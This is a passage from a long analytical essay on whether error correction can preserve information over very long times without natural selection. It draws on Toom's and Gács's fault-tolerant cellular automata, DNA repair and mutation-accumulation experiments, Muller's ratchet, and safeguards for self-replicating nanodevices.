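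He had to overcome large clumps of errors. Suppose all cells start at 0 and noise creates an island of ten 1s in a row. If the cells form a line and each takes the majority value of itself and its two neighbours, the cell at each end of the island stays at 1, because one of its neighbours is also 1. Only further noise moves the ends, which wander at random while new islands form elsewhere. A flat grid does not help if each cell takes the majority value of itself and its four neighbours. Even a corner cell of a square island has two neighbours at 1, so three of the five cells are 1 and the square shrinks only if noise erodes it. If the noise favours 1s even slightly, a large enough island grows.

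Toom's rule is lopsided. Each cell takes the majority of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Without further noise, a square island of nine errors disappears in five steps (north is at the top and east on the right):

```
Start     Step 1    Step 2    Step 3    Step 4    Step 5
1 1 1     1 1 .     1 . .     . . .     . . .     . . .
1 1 1     1 1 1     1 1 .     1 . .     . . .     . . .
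1 1 1     1 1 1     1 1 1     1 1 .     1 . .     . . .
```

The north-eastern corner cell changes to 0 first, because its two relevant neighbours are both 0. This exposes the cells to its west and south, and the edge retreats diagonally. The island does not spread on its other sides, where each outside cell has at most one relevant neighbour at 1. A square with sides of n cells lasts 2n − 1 steps. An island of any shape fits inside a right-angled triangle whose sloping side moves inwards by one cell per step, and a little noise slows that movement without stopping it. The rule treats the two states alike, so a hole of 0s in a field of 1s closes in the same way.

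Toom's stability theorem makes this picture rigorous. Every cell of an infinite grid starts in the same state. Faults may depend on one another to some extent, but for any chosen set of k updates, the probability that all k are faulty must be at most ε^k. Then at every later time, each cell's probability of being in the wrong state is below a bound that does not depend on how much time has passed and that falls to zero as ε does.

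In Pippenger and McCann's model, an adversary who knows where all the faults will occur chooses the state of every faulty cell, and the grid still keeps its bit if faults are rare enough. Changing an input of a majority vote from 0 to 1 can never turn the result from 1 to 0, so an adversary who wants 1s can do no better than choose 1 every time.

Gács (2021), in *A new version of Toom's proof*, shows why errors stay rare. If a cell is wrong and its own last update was not faulty, at least two of the three cells it read must have been wrong. Tracing those errors back produces a tree of causes that ends in faults. Gács proves that a tree containing n faults has at most 4(n − 1) links, so a large tree needs many faults. Each additional fault multiplies the number of possible trees by at most about 1.8 trillion, but multiplies the probability of each tree by ε. If ε is small enough, the fall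 in probability outweighs the growth in the number of trees, and the probabilities of all the trees add up to a small number.

In Gács's version, for a three-dimensional automaton that also computes, a cell is wrong with probability at most 96ε, where ε is the probability that an update is faulty, provided ε is below about 1 in 3.5 trillion. The proof uses a very loose upper bound on the number of trees, so the true limit on ε is probably far higher. Simulations suggest that Toom's rule on a two-dimensional grid can withstand faults in about 6 per cent of updates.

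The three-dimensional automaton, which Gács designed with John Reif, replaces each cell of an ordinary one-dimensional computer with a plane of copies. The copies apply Toom's rule before every step of the calculation. For a finite task, the number of copies per cell grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of cells multiplied by the number of steps. Squaring that product, say from a million to a trillion, quadruples the number of copies.

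### Memory on a line

Toom's rule works because an island of errors on a flat grid has a corner from which the rule can shrink it. An island on a line has only two ends, and the states of the cells around an end do not show which side is wrong. Many researchers therefore expected every noisy one-dimensional automaton to lose its stored state. Gács (1986) disproved this with a hierarchy of cells. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács 2018) presents a more general version in which the cells need not share a clock.

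The design groups neighbouring cells into blocks called colonies. The cells of a colony store the state of one larger, simulated cell in an error-correcting code, and they periodically decode it, compute its next state and encode the result. *A reliable Turing machine* (Çapuni and Gács, 2021) uses a similar plan for a computer with a single processing unit. In that design, each cell also records its address within the colony and the stage the work has reached. The colony performs the main steps three times, then takes the majority result.

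An isolated fault does not damage the larger cell. Roughly speaking, it fails only when two faults occur close together in space and time, so its failure rate is about ε² instead of ε. The larger cells form colonies of their own, which simulate still larger and more reliable cells, and so on. If the basic failure rate is one in a thousand steps, the next two levels fail about once in a million steps and once in a trillion, ignoring constant factors. An island of errors that destroys a whole colony is only one faulty cell at the next level, which corrects it.

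Noise also damages the addresses and timekeeping that the colonies depend on. To repair this damage, the rule erases fragments that do not belong to a complete colony and lets neighbouring colonies rebuild the missing part. This resembles selection, since some structures disappear and others grow into their place. But unlike selection, the rule fixes in advance which structures count as damaged, and growing faster than its neighbours gives a colony no advantage.

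The hierarchy does not have to exist at the start if the machine only needs to remember a small amount of information. In Gács's 2018 construction, all the cells can begin in the same state, and the colonies form as the rule operates. But the construction is complex. The proof runs to about 160 pages, each cell needs a very large number of possible states, and Gács says nobody has found a simple example. As far as he knows, storing one bit on a line of cells takes all the organisation that reliable calculation does.

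### How long finite memories last

An infinite grid can keep a bit for ever, but a finite noisy one will eventually lose it, because there is always some chance that faults will flip every cell at once. A civilisation, however, needs to keep the bit only for a long finite time. In Gács's proof, making the grid finite adds an error term that grows in proportion to time but, if ε is small enough, shrinks exponentially with the grid's width. If each additional row and column cut that term tenfold, adding twenty of each would lengthen the memory's life by a factor of nearly 10²⁰.

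Making an automaton larger lets it store a state for longer only if an infinite automaton with the same rule would keep that state. Otherwise, storage time has a limit that adding cells does not raise. For example, a long line of cells in which each cell adopts the simple majority state of its neighbourhood loses its stored bit, even though it is highly redundant.

Correction must also happen constantly and everywhere. Gács notes in the 2018 paper that running two computers side by side and comparing them from time to time does not work, because both will probably have suffered faults between comparisons. Çapuni and Gács explain that one processing unit cannot maintain a growing memory if every part of it decays, because the number of new errors grows with the memory's size while the unit can correct only a fixed number at each step. They avoid this problem by assuming that only the unit's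 own actions go wrong and that stored symbols stay intact until it returns to them.

### Correction has to discard information

A majority vote turns the inputs 110, 101, 011 and 111 all into 1. The operation is irreversible because nobody can tell from the result which copy was wrong, or whether any was. In a reversible automaton, each arrangement of states has exactly one predecessor, so its history can be run backwards.

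Taati (2021), in *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything*, proves that noisy reversible cellular automata quickly lose stored information. Noise adds randomness at every step, and a reversible rule can move that randomness around but cannot remove it, so it accumulates until nothing else is left. A region n cells across becomes indistinguishable from pure noise after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n.

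His argument for a finite reversible computer shows how quickly noise can erase a stored state. If each bit has a 1 per cent chance of being flipped at each step, the memory's shortfall from complete randomness shrinks by at least 2 per cent per step. A memory of a million bits retains less than one bit of information about its starting state after about 690 steps, and a memory of a trillion bits reaches that point after about 1,370. Squaring the memory's size therefore only doubles its life, whereas under Toom's rule a modest increase in width can multiply that life enormously.

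A reversible circuit can delay the loss of its stored state by starting with spare copies and using them up. Taati describes a construction by Aharonov and colleagues that needs 3^d copies of each input for d steps, or about 3.5 billion for twenty steps. The construction cannot work in a cellular automaton because the number of cells that can influence a given cell grows too slowly with the number of steps.

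A memory that corrects itself for ever must therefore keep releasing heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit releases at least a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. In a solid block of cells, heat production grows with the volume, but heat can leave only through the surface, so Gács concludes that nobody could build his three-dimensional automaton to an arbitrary size. Taati leaves open how much irreversibility reliable calculation needs.

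### What the proofs take for granted

The condition on faults allows some dependence between them but excludes disasters that disable many cells at once. If a single event has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling ten particular cells, ε must be at least 0.5 to satisfy the condition, because 0.5¹⁰ is about one in a thousand. No version of Toom's rule can keep its stored state with that much noise, so the theorem does not cover failures that share a cause, which are common in human institutions.

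Faults must also be temporary. According to Pippenger and McCann, McCann showed that Toom's rule fails if some cells are permanently broken, however few, and that every other two-state rule of its general type on a flat grid fails too. A three-dimensional relative of the rule still works, but heat is a problem for it.

Most importantly, noise in all these models alters the states of cells but never the rule they follow. Çapuni and Gács build the program permanently into their machine, so faults cannot corrupt it. Human judges and archivists have no such protection, so it remains an open question who would correct their errors.

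### What the memory preserves

Under these assumptions, long preservation without selection is provably possible. Toom's rule preserves one bit, which records whether the grid began with all cells at 0 or all at 1. The bit is stored across the whole grid, so although some cells are wrong at any moment, and different ones will be wrong later, a sample of cells from different places almost always gives the right answer.

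The rule does not preserve a picture drawn on the grid, because it erases small patches of 1s whether they are deliberate or accidental. A society that corrected itself this way would keep its majority view and erase dissenting views, even those present from the beginning. Storing a longer message takes additional structure, such as a separate plane of copies for each symbol or Gács's colonies.

It also matters that the states are discrete, because a vote between 0 and 1 removes a small deviation completely, so errors don't accumulate. Averaging copies of a continuous value only slows the drift. If 100 copies all move to their common average at every step, and each then picks up an independent error with standard deviation 1, the average drifts with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step. After 10,000 steps its standard deviation is 10, compared with 100 for a single uncorrected copy, and it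 keeps growing. A civilisation that stores its values as words or symbols can correct the text by voting among copies, though people's understanding of the text may still vary by degrees.

Toom and Gács therefore refute the idea that a system without selection must drift, but not the indispensability claim. A grid that uses only the states of its own cells has no information about the outside world, so it preserves a bad bit as reliably as a good one.

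## Living cells and the limits of repair without selection

Toom's grid keeps its bit because noise never alters the rule that its cells follow. Living cells lack this protection. Their genes encode the enzymes that copy and repair DNA, so a copying error can damage the repair machinery. Cells have still passed on DNA for more than three billion years, but selection was at work the whole time, so we can't tell from that record alone how much of the stability came from repair. To separate the two, biologists have bred organisms in conditions where repair keeps working but selection nearly stops.

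### Three layers of accuracy

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of base, abbreviated A, C, G and T. It normally comes as two paired strands, with A opposite T and C opposite G, so each strand determines the other. *Information Theory, Living Systems, and Communication Engineering* treats this pairing as redundancy by simple repetition. Before a cell divides, the strands separate and enzymes called DNA polymerases build a new partner for each.

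Base pairing gives the first layer of accuracy, since a wrong base fits badly and DNA polymerase mostly rejects it. A mismatch that gets through slows the polymerase, and the end of the new strand shifts to a second site on the enzyme, which cuts off the wrong base. *Fidelity of DNA replication* reports that this proofreading makes copying 100 to 1,000 times more accurate. Mismatch repair deals with errors that escape proofreading. In yeast, according to *Saccharomyces cerevisiae as a Model System for Eukaryotic Cell Biology*, one group of proteins finds the mismatch, an enzyme removes the stretch of strand around it, and the cell fills the gap.

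A human cell has 6.4 billion base pairs to copy at each division. *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* estimates how many errors remain after each layer:

| Layer | Errors per base copied | Errors left in the whole genome |
|---|---|---|
| Base pairing | 1 in 100,000 | about 120,000 |
| Proofreading | 1 in 10 million | about 1,280 |
| Mismatch repair | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 |

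Accuracy costs energy, and mismatch repair uses much more of it per corrected error than proofreading does.

A human generation includes many cell divisions, so the error rate is higher per generation than per division. Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024), in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, put the human rate at about one mutation per hundred million bases per generation, or some 70 new mutations in each newborn.

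When the two strands do not match, proofreading and mismatch repair use the older one as the reference. But the older strand is itself a copy, and the cell keeps no earlier original. If a mismatch lasts until the next division, each strand becomes the template for a new partner, and one daughter cell inherits a matching pair that contains the error. Neither proofreading nor mismatch repair can then detect it. DNA repair therefore greatly slows drift but cannot stop it. If repair alone protected a gene of 1,000 bases, the gene would have about a two-in-three chance of remaining unchanged after 40,000 human generations, or a million years. Over the same period, the whole genome would accumulate about 2.8 million changes, in about 0.04 per cent of its bases.

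Animals also carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent. If a mutation disables one copy, the other often makes enough of the protein. The second copy can serve as a template for repair when damage cuts both strands of the first at the same point. Two copies are too few to correct errors by majority vote, however, and a difference between the mother's version and the father's normally remains.

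### How much text selection can maintain

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a genetic sequence can be before copying errors destroy it. Suppose the sequence has L bases and each base has a probability u of going wrong in copying. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L, or roughly e^(−uL). Suppose also that the fittest version produces s times as many copies as any mutant. It holds its own against the mutants only if s × e^(−uL) is greater than 1, which means that

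L < (ln s)/u

With an error rate of 1 per cent per base and a tenfold selective advantage, the longest sequence that selection can maintain has about 230 bases. Raising the advantage to a hundredfold only doubles that length. Cutting the error rate to one in a million raises it to 2.3 million bases, so better copying extends the limit far more than stronger selection does. If the error rate is too high for the sequence's length, the fittest version is lost among its mutants, an outcome called the error catastrophe.

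*Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calls an error rate of 1 per cent per base optimistic for the first self-copying molecules. At that rate, if the original sequence has a selective advantage of about 2.7 over its mutants, selection can maintain only about 100 bases, enough to specify a protein fragment of 33 amino acids. Accurate copying needs specialised enzymes, enzymes need long genes, and long genes need accurate copying. *Hypercycle* calls this vicious circle Eigen's paradox. Present-day microbes no longer face this problem, and *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* reports that they make only about 0.003 to 0.004 errors per copy of the entire genome.

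Without selection, the fittest sequence has no advantage, so in Eigen's formula s is 1, ln s is zero, and the maximum length is zero. No inherited sequence then lasts for ever unless it is copied perfectly, though one copied accurately can last a very long time. Selection also depends on accurate copying, because once errors exceed the threshold there is no stable sequence for selection to favour.

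*Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* cautions that biologists often misunderstand the threshold. The usual derivation assumes one best sequence and many others that are equally inferior but not lethal. Under other assumptions, the threshold can move or disappear. Nobody can measure u or s for values, so the formula is useful mainly for its logic, which implies that a moral code with many independent provisions needs more accurate transmission than a short one.

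### Ribosomes that build ribosomes

Cells copy DNA more accurately than they transcribe it or make proteins from it. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* gives average error rates of one in 100 million for copying DNA, one in a million for transcribing it into RNA, and one in 10,000 for the ribosomes that read the RNA and assemble proteins.

Ribosomes themselves consist partly of proteins, which earlier ribosomes assembled. A ribosome with faulty parts makes more mistakes, and some of those mistakes end up in the next ribosomes. In the 1960s the chemist Leslie Orgel asked whether this could run out of control. His model, which *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked* restates, is

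next error rate = E + α × present error rate

where E is the error rate of faultless machinery and α measures how strongly faults in the present machinery add to the errors in what it builds. If α is below 1, the error rate converges to E/(1 − α). With E at one in 10,000, an α of 0.5 leads to two errors in 10,000 and an α of 0.9 to ten. If α is exactly 1, the rate rises by another one in 10,000 at every round, and above 1 it rises faster and faster until the cell can no longer make working proteins.

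Kowald (2016), who extends the problem to self-copying spacecraft in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, reports that more detailed models from the 1970s gave the same two outcomes. Above a critical accuracy, where living cells normally operate, the ribosomes settle at a stable error rate. Orgel had suggested that runaway errors cause ageing, but experiments in the 1980s mostly went against this. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* describes tests that found no increase in errors either in human cells after many divisions in culture or in ribosomes from the livers of ageing mice. Some other studies of cultured mammalian cells did find an increase.

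A sufficiently accurate corrector can therefore keep building its own replacements without getting steadily worse, as long as the instructions for building them stay intact. A faulty ribosome does not change the genes for ribosomal proteins, so the next ribosome starts from the same instructions. A mutation in those genes can change E or α for every later generation, and then the cell's stability again depends on DNA copying.

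### Breeding without selection

In a mutation-accumulation experiment, researchers split one stock into many small lines and choose each generation's parents at random. A mutation that halves an animal's litter is then almost as likely to be passed on as a harmless one, as long as the animal can still breed.

Chebib and colleagues ran the first replicated experiment of this kind in a mammal. They bred 55 lines of mice from one brother and sister of an inbred strain, and kept mating brothers with sisters for 21 generations. They also froze embryos descended from the founding pair. When the lines reached generation 16, the researchers thawed the embryos and bred control mice from them, so they could compare the two groups at the same time and in the same conditions.

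Litters in the experimental lines were 3.6 per cent smaller than in the controls. Litter size and the number of surviving offspring fell by about 0.2 per cent per generation on average, but the confidence intervals include zero, so there may have been no real decline. The evidence is stronger for body weight and tail length, which fell by 0.04 to 0.3 per cent per generation.

Without the frozen embryos for comparison, the researchers might have drawn the opposite conclusion, because litter size in the experimental lines rose by 13.5 per cent over the 21 generations. Something in the animals' surroundings had improved enough to outweigh the genetic damage. Rising wealth could hide a decline in a society's values in the same way, and historians have no preserved copy of the earlier society to compare with the later one.

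Reasoning from invertebrates, earlier writers had feared that humans might lose 1 to 5 per cent of their fitness per generation if selection stopped. Chebib and colleagues conclude that the loss should cause no concern in the foreseeable future, but a million years is much longer than that. Humans mutate about twice as fast per generation as mice, so the central estimate for mice suggests that humans would lose 0.4 per cent per generation. If that continued unchanged, fitness would halve in about 170 generations, or 4,300 years, and almost nothing would remain after 40,000 generations. No experiment has come close to testing this extrapolation.

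However, even a little selection can prevent most of the damage. In the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, Chebib and colleagues note, accumulated mutations reduced fitness by about 0.1 per cent per generation, but this loss almost disappeared in populations of just ten worms. Most of the damage must therefore have come from strongly harmful mutations, which weak selection can remove. If cultural errors behave the same way, this is encouraging for a civilisation with a few dozen independent cultures, but not for one with a single world culture.

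The decline is much worse when repair fails as well. *Rapid Increase in frequency of gene copy-number variants during experimental evolution* describes five worm lines in which researchers suppressed a gene for mismatch repair. The average number of offspring fell from 464 to 31 in 50 generations, a loss of 93 per cent. At the usual rate for worms, the loss would have been about 5 per cent. Fitness rose again once the researchers restored repair and let the populations grow.

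A Japanese group led by the biologist Teruhiko Wakayama tried to sustain a line of mice without sexual reproduction. The Sunday Times' *Mouse study shows repeated cloning causes grave genetic mutations* (2026) reports that the group produced 1,206 clones from one female mouse between 2005 and 2025, cloning each generation from the one before. The first 25 generations looked healthy, and in 2013 the researchers concluded that they could probably continue indefinitely, though they had not examined the clones' DNA. Nature Asia's *Genetics* (2026) reports that birth rates began to decline after the 27th generation and fell rapidly after the 40th. The 58th generation died within days of birth.

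Cloning is a less clean test than the breeding experiment, because the clones mutated about three times as fast as mice born from natural mating. But it does show that animals can look healthy for generations while mutations build up.

### Muller's ratchet

The clones' decline resembles Muller's ratchet, which *The Red Queen in mitochondria* defines as the irreversible build-up of harmful mutations in an asexual population. The members with the fewest harmful mutations form the best class. In every generation, some of their offspring gain new harmful mutations and fall out of this class, and eventually, by chance, it may leave no unmutated offspring. Only a rare mutation that reverses an earlier one can then recreate it. The second-best class is now the best, and can be lost in the same way.

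Whether this happens quickly depends on the size of the best class. If each genome receives U new harmful mutations per generation and each reduces fitness by a share d, members of a large population carry U/d of them on average, and the best class has about

N × e^(−U/d)

members out of N. For a population of 10,000 with U = 0.1 and d = 0.02, that is about 67. If the mutation rate doubles, the expected number is less than one, and the ratchet turns at once. A larger population slows it, whereas Eigen's threshold applies even to an infinite population.

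Mixing genes from different lineages can stop the ratchet. If each parent has a damaged copy of a different gene, some of their offspring can inherit good copies of both. Bacteria get a similar benefit by taking up DNA from dead cells. In the model in *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller’s Ratchet*, this DNA carries more harmful mutations on average than the living cells do, yet frequent enough uptake stops the ratchet completely. Occasionally a cell swaps a broken gene for an intact one, and selection then multiplies the repaired cell. Without selection, mixing would move damaged genes between cells but not remove them.

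*The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli* describes *Salmonella* lineages that lost the ability to make some amino acids when they could not exchange genes. It also notes that natural strains of the related bacterium *E. coli* generally keep all 59 genes needed to make amino acids. The ratchet is therefore a danger to small, isolated lineages, but it is not inevitable in asexual species.

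In a culture, the equivalent of the best class would be the last people who still hold an old value intact, and the drift may be irreversible once they are gone.

### Why repair itself decays

These results suggest a strong argument that selection is indispensable. Repair systems evolved through selection, and the genes that encode them mutate like any others. Once selection stops, mutations in those genes accumulate, copying becomes less accurate, and the remaining repair genes decay faster. On this argument, a civilisation that hopes to replace selection with error correction would still need selection to maintain the error correction.

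Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, tested part of this directly. They started 96 lines of yeast that lacked a gene for mismatch repair, an absence that raised the mutation rate about a hundredfold, and restarted each line from a single cell every two days. After about 1,511 generations, 93 lines survived and growth had slowed by 41 per cent on average. They then restored the gene where they could and measured how accurately 44 of the lines copied their DNA. Compared with their ancestor, nineteen had a significantly higher mutation rate and thirteen a significantly lower one, and the average rate had risen. So accuracy tends to decay without selection, but much less uniformly than the argument implies.

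Repair can also decay when it stops making a noticeable difference. In *Mutation accumulation under UV radiation in Escherichia coli*, spontaneous mutation rates rose a few fold in some bacterial lineages grown under ultraviolet light. The light caused so many mutations that the bacteria gained almost nothing from avoiding spontaneous ones, and their error correction deteriorated.

Selection does not always protect repair, either. Twelve populations of *E. coli* have been evolving in Richard Lenski's laboratory for more than 73,000 generations, and *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that some have evolved DNA repair defects that vastly increase their mutation rates. Liu and Zhang note that the populations whose mutation rates rose adapted faster than the rest. Selection favoured the defects because they produced useful mutations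 sooner.

According to the biologist Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis, selection can maintain accuracy only up to a limit. In a sexual species, a gene variant that causes extra mutations soon separates from most of them, because they lie on other chromosomes. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* explains that selection against the variant therefore reflects roughly the harm it does in a single generation. If the variant adds one harmful mutation per hundred offspring, and each such mutation reduces fitness by 0.1 per cent, the variant reduces fitness by an average of 1 part in 100,000. Chance outweighs selection for fitness differences below about 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size, a measure of how strongly chance affects the population. That threshold is 1 in 20,000 when N is 10,000, roughly the human figure, so the variant can spread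 by chance. Selection removes it when N is 10 million, as in yeast, because the threshold falls to 1 in 20 million.

The hypothesis predicts that species with larger populations will copy DNA more accurately. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* finds support for this in single-celled organisms such as yeast, whose mutation rates per generation are two to three orders of magnitude lower than those of vertebrates, but treats it as a less certain explanation for differences among mammals. Liu and Zhang reject the hypothesis. They calculate that yeast mutates at more than 3,000 times the rate the barrier would allow, and think accuracy stops short of the barrier mostly because greater accuracy has drawbacks. Deleting one gene, *PSP2*, cut the mutation rate by 42 per cent but slowed growth in some conditions.

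Redundancy can also erode without selection. When a cell accidentally duplicates a gene, either copy can do the work, so a mutation that damages one does little harm and selection does not remove it. Deacon (2022), in *A degenerative process underlying hierarchic transitions in evolution*, describes two possible outcomes. One copy may degrade until it produces nothing, or both may degrade in different ways until the organism needs the two together, which leaves no spare even though both genes still work. Human haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, shows both outcomes. Its alpha and beta forms come from duplicates of one ancestral gene and now work as a set, while two further duplicates of the beta gene no longer produce any protein.

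Layers of correction can weaken one another in the same way. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* notes that selection acts on the total error rate, so improving one layer of repair can relax selection on the others. In the simulations of *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model*, cells that could correct a badly arranged embryo hid genetic defects from selection, which shifted away from improving the genome and towards improving the ability to correct. A lineage can therefore come to depend more on a good corrector while the thing it corrects gets worse.

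### Repair that somebody maintains

All this evidence concerns repair systems that nobody maintains. Something other than selection may be able to maintain a mechanism that selection built. An engineer with a stored specification of a repair gene can compare the working gene with it and replace a faulty one, even if the fault has not yet reduced any organism's number of descendants. Spare parts need not decay either if something keeps comparing them, as Toom's rule does. An engineer could test a backup by temporarily switching off the main system.

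Chebib and colleagues' frozen embryos suggest how this might work. They were a reference that did not pass through the generations, and DNA repair never has such a reference. If breeders restarted every line from the freezer every twenty generations, no line would ever carry more than twenty generations' worth of new mutations, however long the programme ran. The breeders could do this without letting unfit lines die out, as long as they kept the freezer running and the embryos sound.

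Copying could also be more accurate than evolution has made it. Liu and Zhang suggest that genome editing could lower mutation rates, and *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* infers that there is substantial unused capacity for accuracy, because bacteria that lacked mismatch repair still became more accurate. Kowald accepts that a self-copying machine could in principle avoid an error catastrophe, as cells do.

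The engineering reply is weakest where it relies on people or machines to do the maintenance. Someone has to pay for the freezer, check the specification against other copies, and still want the original. Competition makes this harder. Liu and Zhang cite experiments in which bacteria with relatively high mutation rates often outcompeted those with lower rates within 100 generations, and others in which viruses could copy themselves faster only by copying less accurately. A lineage that spends resources on accurate repair may therefore lose to one that doesn't, which supports the inescapability claim wherever many lineages compete.

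Existing biological experiments do not show whether maintenance of this kind could last a million years. Mutation-accumulation experiments show that repair relying on an inherited reference greatly slows decay but does not stop it. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with an outside reference and a staff to maintain it, and the staff would be the hardest part to test. Even if such maintenance succeeded completely, it would only preserve the founders' genes, including any that no longer suited the world outside the laboratory.

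## Self-replicating nanodevices and interstellar probes

Cells acquired their repair machinery through natural selection, but engineers designing a self-copying machine could decide from the start how it would store, copy and check its instructions. A machine that could multiply for thousands of generations without evolving would be strong evidence against Perry Metzger's claim that escaping Darwinian evolution is like escaping gravity.

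In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky illustrates his reply, that selection pressure may be too weak to matter, with nanodevices, hypothetical robots of molecular size that would build copies of themselves atom by atom. Nobody has made one. Carefully designed nanodevices would fail several of the seven conditions he sets for selection to build complex adaptations:

| Condition | Carefully designed nanodevices |
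|---|---|
| The entities replicate | Met |
| Their characteristics vary substantially | Not met, because the copies are molecularly precise |
| Their rates of reproduction vary substantially | Not met, because nearly identical devices copy themselves at nearly the same speed |
| Characteristics stay correlated with reproduction | Unlikely for random assembly errors |
| Offspring inherit characteristics accurately over many generations | Met for the instructions |
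| New individuals often make up a large share of the breeding population | Met only until the raw material runs out |
| All this continues through many iterations | Not met |

Yudkowsky's argument relies mainly on the lack of variation. In the Price equation, the change that selection produces depends on covariance, which can be small even when the correlation is strong. If one of two closely correlated quantities ranges only from 50.0001 to 50.0009, their covariance is tiny, and so is the change that selection can produce. Designers who cannot abolish selection may still be able to remove nearly all the variation it acts on.

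### Encrypted blueprints

After a 1999 workshop, a group convened by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, wrote safety guidelines for self-replicating nanodevices. The guidelines recommend that any device carrying its own blueprint should "encrypt it such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint".

One changed base in DNA usually alters a single protein slightly or not at all, so many genomes that differ slightly from a working one also work, and a lineage can evolve in small steps. Encrypting a nanodevice's blueprint with a suitable cipher removes these small steps, because every bit of the decrypted blueprint then depends on every bit of the encrypted one. If a single encrypted bit flips, about half the decrypted bits come out wrong and the device receives gibberish. Even if as many as one random blueprint in 10³⁰ described a machine able to copy itself,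 a population that made 10¹⁵ copying errors would have only one chance in 10¹⁵ of producing a working mutant.

Selection still removes devices with scrambled blueprints, since they leave no descendants, but slightly better variants never appear, so none can spread. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes replicators that never vary as "units of selection". To be units of evolution, they would have to vary as well as multiply and inherit traits.

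Encryption exposes errors without repairing them. It makes a small fault fatal, so the population loses a whole device to each error. A checksum, a short number computed from the entire blueprint, can have the same effect. Freitas and Merkle suggest using it as an activation key, so that a wrong number halts construction or makes the device mark itself for disposal. Designers could lose fewer devices by storing several copies of the blueprint, repairing faults by majority vote, and using the checksum to stop only the devices in which the repair failed.

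Spare instructions that nothing checks are a different sort of redundancy, and they can make evolution easier by letting mutations accumulate. Freitas and Merkle cite a finding that populations of robots with larger genotypes reach higher fitness. They also advise against letting machines exchange instructions the way sexual organisms exchange genes. They expect human designs to be brittle in any case, because small random changes usually break them, whereas every living organism descends from a long line of ancestors that survived such changes.

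Decrypting an encrypted blueprint takes time and energy, and a lineage that cannot vary cannot adapt when its surroundings change. Unencrypted replicators that compete for the same materials may therefore displace encrypted ones. Encryption can stop a population from evolving internally, but it cannot prevent selection between that population and its rivals.

### Errors outside the blueprint

Assembly errors can also pass from parent to offspring without any change in the instructions. Yudkowsky compares them to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A robot arm that fails to place one carbon atom may build arms that lack that atom and fail to place it in turn, even though every device holds perfect instructions. A checksum cannot detect this fault because it checks only the instructions.

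Yudkowsky doubts that selection could achieve much by acting on such errors. He imagines a device that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a lucky defect that saves one atom, shortening the time to 999.99999 seconds. The defective line would take about 100 million generations, or more than 3,000 years, to double its numbers relative to the others. But unchecked doubling would turn one device into about 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe, after 266 generations, or three days. By then the defective line would have gained less than two parts in a million, so the devices would run out of material long before selection had any noticeable effect.

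Once growth stops, selection can continue only if new devices keep replacing many of the old ones. Yudkowsky suggests a swarm that had consumed the whole Earth might replace its parts so slowly that less than one generation would pass before the Sun died.

A civilisation that used nanodevices for everyday work would constantly replace worn ones. If each device lasted a year, a million years would contain a million generations. Over that time, a reproductive advantage of one part in 100 million per generation would raise a line's relative numbers by only 1 per cent, but an advantage of 1 per cent per generation would multiply them about 21,000-fold in the first 1,000 generations. The safety of a long-lived population therefore depends on how large the effects of heritable assembly errors can be. Freitas and Merkle quote Yudkowsky's proposal that designers audit a replicator against its probable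 mutations before anyone builds it.

### A broken stop switch

Complex adaptations require Yudkowsky's conditions, but a dangerous change can be simple. A reader of his post imagines nanodevices that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit shuts replication off. If a mutation disables the circuit in one device, its descendants copy themselves without limit. If copying takes 1,000 seconds, that device would have more than a trillion descendants after 40 doublings, which take about 11 hours.

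This is the most serious objection to Yudkowsky's argument, because the mutation only has to break something. Human values could change in a similar way. A colony could outgrow its neighbours without a new ideology, just by dropping a rule that slows its growth, such as a limit on how much of a planet it may use. Restraints are easier to lose than complex skills, and losing them may bring an immediate advantage.

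Encryption answers part of the objection. A random change in the encrypted code scrambles the whole blueprint, so it cannot disable only the switch. A heritable defect in the switch's hardware could still do so. A safer design would prevent a device from copying itself unless it receives an outside input. The Foresight Institute's guidelines suggest devices that need a broadcast signal, or an artificial "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. A device that needs such a vitamin would have to gain the ability to make it before it could multiply freely. That is a complex adaptation, so Yudkowsky's conditions apply again.

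Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes machines that store no instructions and receive encrypted ones by broadcast. This keeps the reference copy of the instructions outside the lineage, where the machines' copying errors cannot alter it, as the mouse breeders did with their frozen embryos. The machines' behaviour then depends on whoever runs the transmitter. Jacobstein also argues that molecular manufacturing does not need autonomous replicators, since specialised tools in a factory could do the work. He concedes that a determined group could still build them deliberately, though with considerable difficulty, and no safeguard against accidental mutation would prevent that.

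### Selection at a colonisation frontier

Selection can also favour a type that existed from the beginning, without any mutation. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applies this idea to the settlement of space. In his model, a colony grows at a star and then launches seeds, which travel to other stars and found new colonies. The expected number of seeds that survive the journey is

G = R/(C × A)

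where R is the colony's resources after fixed costs, C is the cost of launching one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive.

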